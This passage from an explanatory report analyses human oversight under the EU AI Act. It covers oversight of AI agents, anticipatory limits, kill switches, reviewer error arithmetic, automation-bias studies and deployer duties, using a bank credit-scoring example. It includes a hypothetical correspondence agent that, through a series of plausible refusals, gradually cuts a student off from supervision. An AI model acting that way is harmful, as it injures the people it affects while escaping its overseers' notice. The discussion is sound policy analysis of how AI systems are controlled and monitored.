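Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, writing down each person's role and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. A bank could have the same problem if the loan officer assumed the risk department would catch bad scores, while the risk department assumed the officer had read the file.

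The same person can also take part in a decision and oversee it, as when a loan officer must approve every refusal. Baum and Laux argue that this makes the officer familiar with the work but may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. They propose adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Both seem feasible for a large bank, but a lender with three employees may have nobody independent to appoint.

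### Does every decision need a human?

Apart from the rule on biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the penalties that courts can enforce, interprets the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. This is fair for individual decisions, but Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign someone to oversight, so a bank can't comply by buying software with an override button and leaving it unattended.

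Periodic review alone would probably not be enough for credit scoring either. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", so someone must be able to intervene in individual cases, which monthly statistics don't allow. A bank can reverse a refusal later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. Where a late correction is of little use, as when a benefits office stops someone's only income, the requirement that oversight fit the risk strongly supports review before the decision takes effect.

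Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and many lawyers read it as requiring a human in the decision chain. Baum and Laux point out that an employee who approves everything without thinking can fill that role without providing any oversight. They think well-prepared monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better. But the bank must comply with both laws, so good monitoring does not excuse an automated refusal that the GDPR forbids.

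### What "effectively overseen" could mean

The Act does not define effective oversight. On the weakest reading, the provider only has to supply oversight functions, so a working override button is enough. On the strictest reading, oversight is effective only if it actually reduces harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues assess it. Baum and Laux take a position in between, defining a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce its risks.

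The middle reading fits the text best. Under Article 14, people must be *able* to oversee the system effectively and oversight must *aim* to reduce risks, so a vendor does not break the law whenever an officer misses an error. But the word "effectively" would add nothing if a button that no ordinary officer could use in time were enough. An authority could test whether oversight is effective by giving trained officers files with planted errors, under normal working conditions, and checking whether they can find and correct them.

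Such a test would still need a pass threshold, which Article 14 doesn't set. Baum and Laux acknowledge that it is hard to say how much risk reduction is sufficient without an agreed measure of "safe enough". Official guidance hasn't set a threshold either. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists Commission drafts on classifying high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents, but none on human oversight.

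The firms will also need evidence that oversight was possible. Janssen argues that a well-structured record can help show this but does not itself fulfil the duties in Articles 14 and 26. The bank could record who was authorised to override each score, how long that person had the file, and what information the screen displayed.

### AI agents

These rules are easiest to apply when a system produces one score for a person to consider. Suppose the vendor now sells an agent that collects bank statements, asks applicants for missing documents, checks registers, assesses each borrower and sends the decision. It handles hundreds of applications an hour, each with dozens of steps. Reading every step would take so many officers that the bank would have little reason to use the agent.

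Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents. Overseers would have to understand an agent's behaviour in real time and have the technical means to halt or reverse its actions. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions can't be undone.

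This argument is strongest for agents that act in unfamiliar situations or do irreversible things. In lending, the vendor can avoid much of the difficulty through design, for example by having the agent hold its refusals in a queue for 24 hours so that an officer has time to withdraw them or use a stop button before they take effect. But the delay doesn't help the officer notice which of several thousand refusals is wrong.

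One response is to vary the oversight within the same task. The agent might look up a public register without asking, but need approval before sending a refusal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires the level of oversight to be chosen for each instance, and that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents while they run can do this. This is a sensible way to design an agent, but the legal claim goes further than the text of Article 14, which requires measures that fit the risks, autonomy and context of the *system* and does not expressly require a separate decision for every action.

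#### Setting limits in advance

People can also control an agent before it acts. Baum and Laux give the example of an autonomous car. It brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust its braking sensitivity beforehand.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a method for agents. The person in charge first writes down the rules, values and limits the agent must respect, and when it must hand over to a human. The agent then works within them. Afterwards the person inspects what it did and revises the limits, and the cycle repeats.

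Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. It might decline a series of meetings, each for a plausible reason, and gradually cut a student off from supervision. Requiring approval for each message would defeat the agent's purpose and might not reveal the pattern. A better approach is to specify in advance that supervision requests are not routine, then check how the agent has treated them.

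The bank could similarly forbid its lending agent to contact an applicant's employer, require it to hand over any file with conflicting income documents, and have it pause if the day's refusal rate rises by more than a fifth. An officer would handle the escalated files, and a colleague would read a sample of the others each week and adjust the rules.

Baum and colleagues argue that this method is compatible with Article 14 if people can express the limits as reasons, inspect the agent's conduct against them, and change them. They match these conditions to the abilities to understand, interpret, override and stop the system, but they match none to awareness of automation bias. This omission matters because an officer who reads the agent's own account of its work may trust it too much, just as they might trust a score too much.

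Timing is another legal difficulty, because Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use. Limits that the vendor fixes once before the sale are ordinary design. Baum and Laux count advance limits as a form of human involvement only if someone can revise them based on how the system behaves in operation. The legal argument for this method therefore depends on the weekly inspection.

Both firms would again have duties. The bank would probably write and revise the limits under Article 26, while the vendor would have to build an agent that follows them and keeps readable records. The failure would be the bank's if it had set no rule for handling conflicting documents, and the vendor's if the agent did not follow the rule the bank had set.

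Baum and colleagues recognise that a firm could turn all this into "oversight theatre", with well-kept rules and inspection records that change nothing. Their account covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it applies to institutions or to agents that negotiate with one another. This is a serious limitation for the AI Act, because the deployer of a high-risk agent will usually be an institution such as a bank, an employer or a public authority.

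They conclude that current agents do not appear to meet their three conditions, and that if this form of oversight is necessary, firms should postpone high-risk uses until agents meet them. The Act supports a similar conclusion. In Article 14, the words "when technically feasible" qualify only the measures that the provider builds into the system, not the basic requirement that people can oversee it effectively. A vendor that can't meet that requirement may not sell the agent for high-risk uses. It could instead sell a less autonomous version that gathers and checks the documents at full speed but leaves the loan decision to an officer.

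## Does human oversight catch a system's errors?

Reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but they also overturn some of its correct results, so a review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a scoring system is wrong in a share *p* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of those errors and overturns a share *f* of the correct results. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

p × h > (1 − p) × f

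For example, if a bank's system gets 100 of 1,000 loan applications wrong, an officer who corrects 30% of the errors leaves 70. If the officer also overturns 5% of the 900 correct results, that adds 45 new errors, and the total rises from the original 100 to 115.

The better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The table shows how the same officer would do with three different systems, again over 1,000 applications.

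| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

This officer corrects as many errors as they introduce when the system is wrong in about one case in seven. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, they must be more than 49 times as likely.

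The kind of error matters as well as the total number. Suppose the system's 100 errors are all wrongful refusals, and the officer's 45 are all loans to people who can't repay. Review then gives 30 people loans they should have had, but it also produces 45 bad loans. That is worthwhile only if correcting a wrongful refusal is worth more than avoiding one and a half bad loans. A bank would probably reject that trade-off, but a benefits office deciding on someone's only income might well accept a similar one.

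### What happens when people review AI advice

Doubts about human review predate the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity. In 2022 Green argued that government policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

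*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost performance in decision tasks and gained in tasks that involved creating something. They also lost performance where the AI was better than the people and gained where it was not, which fits the arithmetic above. The benchmark is demanding, since a combination can fall short of the better partner and still beat the worse one.

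#### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested professionals on the kinds of decision the Act covers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose did well.

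One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

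Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the professionals trusted the AI too little. Its advice influenced them enough to reverse a gender bias, but even when its grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The experiment rewarded participants for performance, not fairness. The discriminatory AI was more accurate on the researchers' data, so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Real employers and lenders may have the same reason. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

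*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 members of the US public screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates: two qualified White candidates, two equally qualified candidates from another racial group, and one who was clearly unsuitable. Without advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a well-paid job, they favoured that group about 90% of the time. They also followed milder biases, modelled on those of real language models, almost exactly. Even participants who rated the advice as poor changed their choices.

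Because the qualified candidates were equally good, no single choice was a mistake, and following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The discrimination was in the overall pattern, which is hard to detect from only a few shortlists. An employer is therefore unlikely to prevent it just by telling each recruiter to watch for bias.

#### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers also find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the written rules. In one table the figure was correct, but workers had to know a technical distinction to see why, and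 only 21% accepted it.

A bank therefore can't assume that an officer who spots mistyped incomes will also notice when the system misapplies a rule about self-employed applicants. More than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues used to measure performance were wrong, so even a mediocre reviewer could improve on them. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, workers who caught 31% of the errors and overturned 5% of the correct figures would have added more errors than they caught.

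#### Doctors and automation bias

Many recent experiments involve doctors and focus on automation bias, which can lead people to accept wrong advice or miss a problem the machine did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them worse than the baseline.

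Other studies found less automation bias or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies, often paid online workers, had little incentive to check the advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists were experts reading mammograms. Beck and colleagues also found that a bonus for accuracy made no difference, although it was only 75 pence and only the most accurate tenth of workers received it.

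Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The notes of doctors who had this help did not differ detectably from the notes of doctors who worked without it, so the doctors do not seem to have simply copied the chatbot. But the comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

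According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A bank may therefore be able to reduce this bias by changing how its officers review files.

### Explanations and training

Showing officers the reasons for a score helps in some cases and misleads in others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. An officer can quickly check "two missed payments" against the applicant's file, but not a chart of 40 weighted inputs. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw how much each characteristic, including gender, contributed to an applicant's grade, and still followed the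 discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no significant benefit. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it at least 63% of the time.

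However, GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Better advice may therefore explain part of the improvement, and the experiment is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

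Training alone is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Doctors offered suggestions with errors in three of the six cases scored 14 points lower than those offered error-free suggestions.

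The trial had no untrained group, so it can't measure how much the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Still, the trained doctors did not make up for the AI's errors. A bank that sends its officers on a two-day course should not assume they will do better.

Wilson and colleagues tested a form of bias training by having some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before screening CVs. These participants chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

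In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were more negative about AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also overturned more correct figures. If a system is rarely wrong, choosing sceptical reviewers could therefore do more harm than good.

### Warnings and independent judgement

A more promising remedy is to show reviewers when an output is likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the margin of error was wide, from 1.4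 to 13.9 points.

The doctors received both signals together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Half of the cases contained planted errors, far more than a bank should expect from a usable credit model. A credit vendor could still try something similar, such as marking scores that are based on short credit files or that differ from a second model's. But a green light on a wrong score might persuade the officer to stop checking it.

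Officers could also judge each application before they see the score. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. The officer might record a provisional decision, then see the score and look more closely if the two disagree. This takes longer than checking the system's score, because the officer has to assess the whole application. Relying less on the system also does not necessarily reduce errors. If officers stick to their own wrong decisions, they will overturn more of the system's correct ones.

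### Planted errors and lighter workloads

A bank can test its officers with planted errors, as an authority can. It should also add correct test files to measure how many results they wrongly overturn. Counting overrides can't replace these tests, because the count doesn't distinguish correct overrides from wrong ones. The officer in the first example overturned 75 of 1,000 results, and 45 of those overrides were wrong.

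The experiments with radiologists and doctors used the same technique, so it works as a measurement. They did not examine whether regular tests also keep officers alert. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays. A bank would have to vary the planted errors, because Beck and colleagues' results suggest that people who catch typing errors won't necessarily catch rule-based ones.

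The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory tests of oversight when the Act was still a proposal. Article 14 does not expressly require them.

The evidence for limiting workloads is mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. In their own experiment, workers who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures, so their accuracy hardly changed. In the statistical model, workers who took longer were more accurate, but a simple comparison showed almost no link between time and accuracy. Workers also chose their own pace, so the result does not show that giving someone more time would improve their work.

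A bank can also reduce the number of files its officers read by choosing which ones to give them. The German research institute HIIG argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases. Suppose an officer has 2,000 minutes, enough for two minutes on each of 1,000 applications or ten minutes on each of 200. The bank selects the 200 applications closest to the cut-off, which contain 60 of the system's 100 errors. Even if the extra time doesn't make the officer more accurate, they correct 18 errors and add seven, so the total falls from 100 to 89. If they read all 1,000 files, the total rises to 115.

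But nobody would then look at the other 40 errors. Some could be serious, such as a very low score for someone whose repaid mortgage the system still counts as a debt. The bank would also need to check a random sample of the remaining files and give applicants a way to object.

### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

Suppose a system refuses an applicant because of a debt they have already repaid, and a bank officer with two minutes per file confirms the refusal. The bank can tell the applicant that a trained employee made the decision, and blame the employee for missing the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

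Green made a similar charge against governments, arguing that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. *Humanwashing* extends the criticism to companies that use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a product sound safe without showing that the person has any effect.

In an extreme example from The Parliament Magazine, a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 after driving itself for almost 20 minutes. The car alerted the person officially supervising it from the driver's seat 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react.

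*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that someone can be held responsible only if the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. The officer with two minutes per file probably doesn't meet this condition, but the managers who set the time limit may. The AI Act is consistent with this view because it places duties on the vendor and the bank, not on the officer. That does not stop the bank from disciplining the officer. *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says that reviewers should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions.

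Defenders of oversight can reply that it also lets a person hear an applicant's objection and change the result. Cases with objections are more likely to contain errors, because applicants often know which facts are wrong. If half of 100 objections are justified, even the officer from the first example would correct 15 errors and add only two or three. Reviewing objections is then much more useful than reading every file, although it does nothing for people who don't object.

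Oversight can also protect people's dignity. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act, argues that fairness includes accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want a person to consider their circumstances, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But that person has to read the case, and an official who confirms hundreds of decisions a day offers the applicant little empathy.

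People can also look for faults in the system as a whole, such as a racial bias that no single shortlist reveals. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Joint Research Centre's findings, recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses the biases of both people and AI, with continuous monitoring of outcomes. The ability to find such faults is a good reason to keep people involved, but it supports regular statistical checks more than having a person approve every decision.

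The last reply is that Green's criticism applies to nominal oversight, whereas the Act requires effective oversight. The EDPS (2026) likewise states in a checklist that effectiveness depends significantly on how organisations design and implement oversight. This reply holds only if someone checks whether the oversight works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that regulators can mainly observe procedure, such as whether a firm assigned and trained a reviewer, and that this is a poor guide to whether the reviewer can overrule the system. Results from tests with planted errors would give an authority better evidence than a training certificate. But a bank has a reason not to run such a test unless somebody requires it, because the results would show if its officers miss most of the errors.

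## What must a firm that deploys a high-risk system do?

Suppose the bank has bought the vendor's scoring system and wants to start using it in January 2028, a month after the duties for Annex III systems begin. Article 26 governs how the bank uses the system, and Article 27 requires the bank to assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted in May that the Commission's draft guidelines covered only classification and that guidance on compliance would follow. Banks that began preparing at that time had to work mainly from the articles of the Act.

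### Following the instructions, with suitable data

The bank must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the instructions for use. Telling staff to read the manual is unlikely to be enough. If the instructions limit the system to consumer loans, the bank could set up its software to block business loan applications. If the instructions define income as monthly income after tax, the application form should ask for that figure.

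Small departures from the instructions can change decisions. In the scoring formula used earlier, each euro of monthly income adds 0.05 points, and an applicant with €2,000 a month scored 430, 20 points too few for a loan. If the bank entered their pre-tax income of €2,600 instead, the score would rise to 460 and the bank would grant a loan that the applicant may not be able to repay.

Under Article 26(4), the bank must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, but only to the extent that it controls them. It controls its own application form, but has little control over a payment history that the system fetches from a credit agency. Representativeness makes more sense as a standard for the inputs as a whole than for one applicant's details. For example, the inputs might not be representative if the vendor designed the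 model for salaried employees and most of the bank's applicants are seasonal workers. Article 26(4) does not mention accuracy, so a mistyped income is mainly a matter for the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

Following the vendor's instructions does not excuse a breach of other law. If the instructions recommend a cut-off that unlawfully disadvantages women, the bank is still responsible for the discrimination.

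### Monitoring, suspension and logs

The bank must assign suitable people to oversee the system and must also monitor how the system works, based on the instructions. Its required response to a problem depends on the type of problem.

| What the bank finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Evidence relevant to the vendor's own monitoring, such as more defaults than the model predicted | Inform the vendor |
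| Reason to think that the system may present a risk even when the bank follows the instructions | Inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use |
| A serious incident | Inform the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority |

Article 79(1) takes its meaning of "risk" from product-safety law, where it covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One mistaken refusal would not oblige the bank to suspend the system, but evidence that the model refuses reliable borrowers from one ethnic group twice as often as those from other groups probably would.

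The article contains no test for when the bank may start using the system again. A bank that has kept only a few loan officers could not suspend its scoring system for long without also suspending most of its lending, so it has a strong reason to decide that a risk is not serious enough to require suspension. It should therefore plan how to handle applications without the system.

Speed matters most for serious incidents, because the vendor's deadline for reporting to the authority can start when the bank becomes aware of the incident. If the bank spends ten days discussing whether its refusals amount to unlawful discrimination, the vendor may have only five of its 15 days left. If the bank cannot reach the vendor, the reporting rules for providers apply to the bank, with the necessary changes. The Commission has proposed a reporting template for high-risk systems, according to Latvijas Banka.

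The bank must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Other law, in particular data-protection law, can change that minimum. Six months is short for lending, since a borrower may default years after the decision. If the system runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control the logs, so the bank should secure access to them in the contract.

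### Where banking rules count as compliance

Article 26 makes two concessions to financial institutions that have internal governance duties under EU financial services law, but none to employers or benefits offices. These institutions count as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with those governance rules, and they keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

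The concession on monitoring probably does not extend to the duties to suspend use and to report risks and incidents. Those duties are in the same part of Article 26(5), but the concession refers only to "the monitoring obligation". A bank would be unwise to assume that its governance rules replace the other duties as well.

Much of banking regulation exists to keep banks solvent, so a model that predicts defaults well can satisfy a bank's risk committee while treating some applicants unfairly. A bank can avoid this by adding refusal and error rates for different groups to the reports the committee already receives.

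In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBAs AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the EBA also listed banking duties related to the Act's high-risk requirements, including requirements for which the Act contains no derogation. For those requirements, a bank may be able to reuse its existing procedures, but it still has to check them against the Act, because two laws can be compatible without requiring the same things.

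Banks also do not always apply existing rules well to AI. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found only a few firms that effectively applied data-management standards and adjusted them to AI models, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. Banks had at least begun to inventory their AI systems and assess their own compliance.

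### Telling workers and applicants

Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. This duty would apply if the bank bought a system that rates its staff for promotion. It probably does not apply to the loan officers in the credit example, because the scoring system they use assesses applicants. It would apply to them if the bank introduced an AI system that used their override rates to evaluate their performance.

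Article 26(7) requires the employer to inform workers but does not require it to consult them or obtain their agreement. National law or a collective agreement may require more, and the Act expressly allows rules that are more favourable to workers.

Under Article 26(11), a deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people must also tell those people that they are subject to it. The bank therefore has to tell loan applicants about the scoring system even if an officer takes every decision. An employer has to tell job applicants about CV-ranking software even though they never see it. This duty is wider than the disclosure rule for chatbots, which covers only people who interact with the machine.

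Article 26(11) doesn't specify when or how to inform people. According to the Act's recitals, the notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. A bank could write on its application form, "An AI system estimates how likely you are to repay. If we refuse your application, you can ask us to explain the system's role." If the bank only mentioned the system on page 14 of its privacy policy, most applicants wouldn't learn about it, and it is doubtful whether this would count as informing them.

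### Data protection and registration

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Scoring loan applicants is a typical case. Where the bank must carry out this assessment, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires it to use the information it received from the vendor under Article 13. For instance, if the vendor warns that the model is unreliable for short credit files, the bank should list this among the risks and state what it intends to do about it.

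Public authorities must also register in the EU database. A benefits office, for example, registers itself and its use of the system, and its entry includes summaries of its data protection and fundamental rights assessments. The office must also check whether the vendor has registered the system. If the vendor has not, the office may not use the system and must inform the vendor or distributor.

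A private bank has no such duty. The public can therefore look up which benefits offices use a particular system, but usually not which banks do, though both may refuse people based on its output.

Police have additional duties when they use AI to identify people in recorded footage. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they generally need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They must also report annually on their use of these systems. All deployers must cooperate with authorities that take action concerning a high-risk system.

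### Who must assess the effects on rights?

A fundamental rights impact assessment examines how a firm's use of a system may affect rights such as non-discrimination, privacy and social security. Article 27 requires this assessment from public bodies and from private firms that provide public services, for any use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The article also requires one from anyone who deploys a high-risk system for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

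| Deployer and use | Is an assessment required? |
|---|---|
| Bank that scores consumer-loan applicants | Yes |
| Insurer that prices life insurance for individuals | Yes |
| Benefits office that checks eligibility | Yes |
| City council that ranks job applicants | Yes, because it is a public body |
| Supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with the same software | No |
| Public water company that uses AI as a safety component | No, because critical infrastructure is excluded |
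| Motor insurer that prices by driving behaviour | No, because the system is not high-risk |

The Act does not define "public services". The recitals give education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of tasks in the public interest, so a private company that runs social housing for a city would probably be covered, though a private landlord who lets three flats probably would not.

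The difference between the council's duties and the supermarket's is hard to justify from an applicant's point of view. Rejected candidates can suffer the same discrimination from either employer, and the supermarket may reject far more of them. The legislature had some reason to treat public bodies more strictly, since they are directly bound to respect fundamental rights and people often cannot go elsewhere. Employment law, discrimination law and the GDPR still apply to the supermarket, and it may have to make a data protection assessment. But it does not have to send the authority an assessment of how its hiring system affects people's rights.

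### The bank's assessment

The assessment has six required parts. The bank could fill them in as follows, using invented figures.

| Required part | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The system scores every consumer-loan application, and the bank normally refuses applicants who score below 450 |
| Period and frequency of use | Daily from January 2028 for three years, for about 60,000 applications a year |
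| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, in particular recent immigrants and young adults with short credit files |
| Specific risks of harm to them | In the vendor's tests, the model refused 12% of reliable borrowers with short files, compared with 5% of other reliable borrowers |
| How it will carry out human oversight | An officer with authority to approve the loan reads every refusal of an applicant with a short file |
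| What it will do if the risks materialise | A named manager can suspend the system, and a separate team handles complaints within ten days |

The fourth part is the most useful, because it lets the bank estimate the harm. If 3,000 reliable applicants a year have short files, the model wrongly refuses 360 of them. At the ordinary rate of 5% it would refuse 150, so the weakness causes 210 extra wrongful refusals a year. The bank can then compare remedies, such as asking these applicants for rent records, switching off scoring for short files and having officers decide, or buying another system.

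The bank depends on the vendor for the 12% figure because its own past loans show repayment only for people it accepted. If the instructions for use contain no error rates for short files, the bank should ask for them before it buys the system.

Article 27 does not prescribe a method for judging how serious a risk is. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. It does not use numeric scores or average the results across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible. Suppose the bank gave discrimination the highest rating, 4, and gave privacy, consumer protection and freedom of expression a 1 each. The average would be a reassuring 1.75, even though the discrimination risk is very serious.

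A bank could use this approach but does not have to. The Commission's research department published similar advice by the law professor Alessandro Mantelero on how to identify, analyse and manage the risks. The note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), is also addressed to researchers and is expressly not official EU guidance.

The bank must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. It may rely on an earlier assessment for a similar case, or on one made by the vendor. It must update the information if it considers that anything in the six parts has changed. For example, if the bank decided in 2029 that officers would read only a sample of short-file refusals, the description of oversight would be out of date. Article 27 does not specify whether the bank must notify the authority again after an update.

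### Notification, the template and the 2026 changes

After the assessment, the bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed template. The authority does not have to approve the assessment, so the bank can start using the system without waiting for a reply. Public bodies and firms may be exempt from notification if the authority has allowed the system onto the market before the usual conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

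In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that the AI Office drafted with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft turns the six parts of Article 27 into questions. An accompanying notice explains who must make the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

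Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer may cross-reference the relevant sections of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, or copy them in. The template must allow for this where relevant. Under the earlier wording, which Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act shows as deleted, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection assessment where the latter already met some of the obligations.

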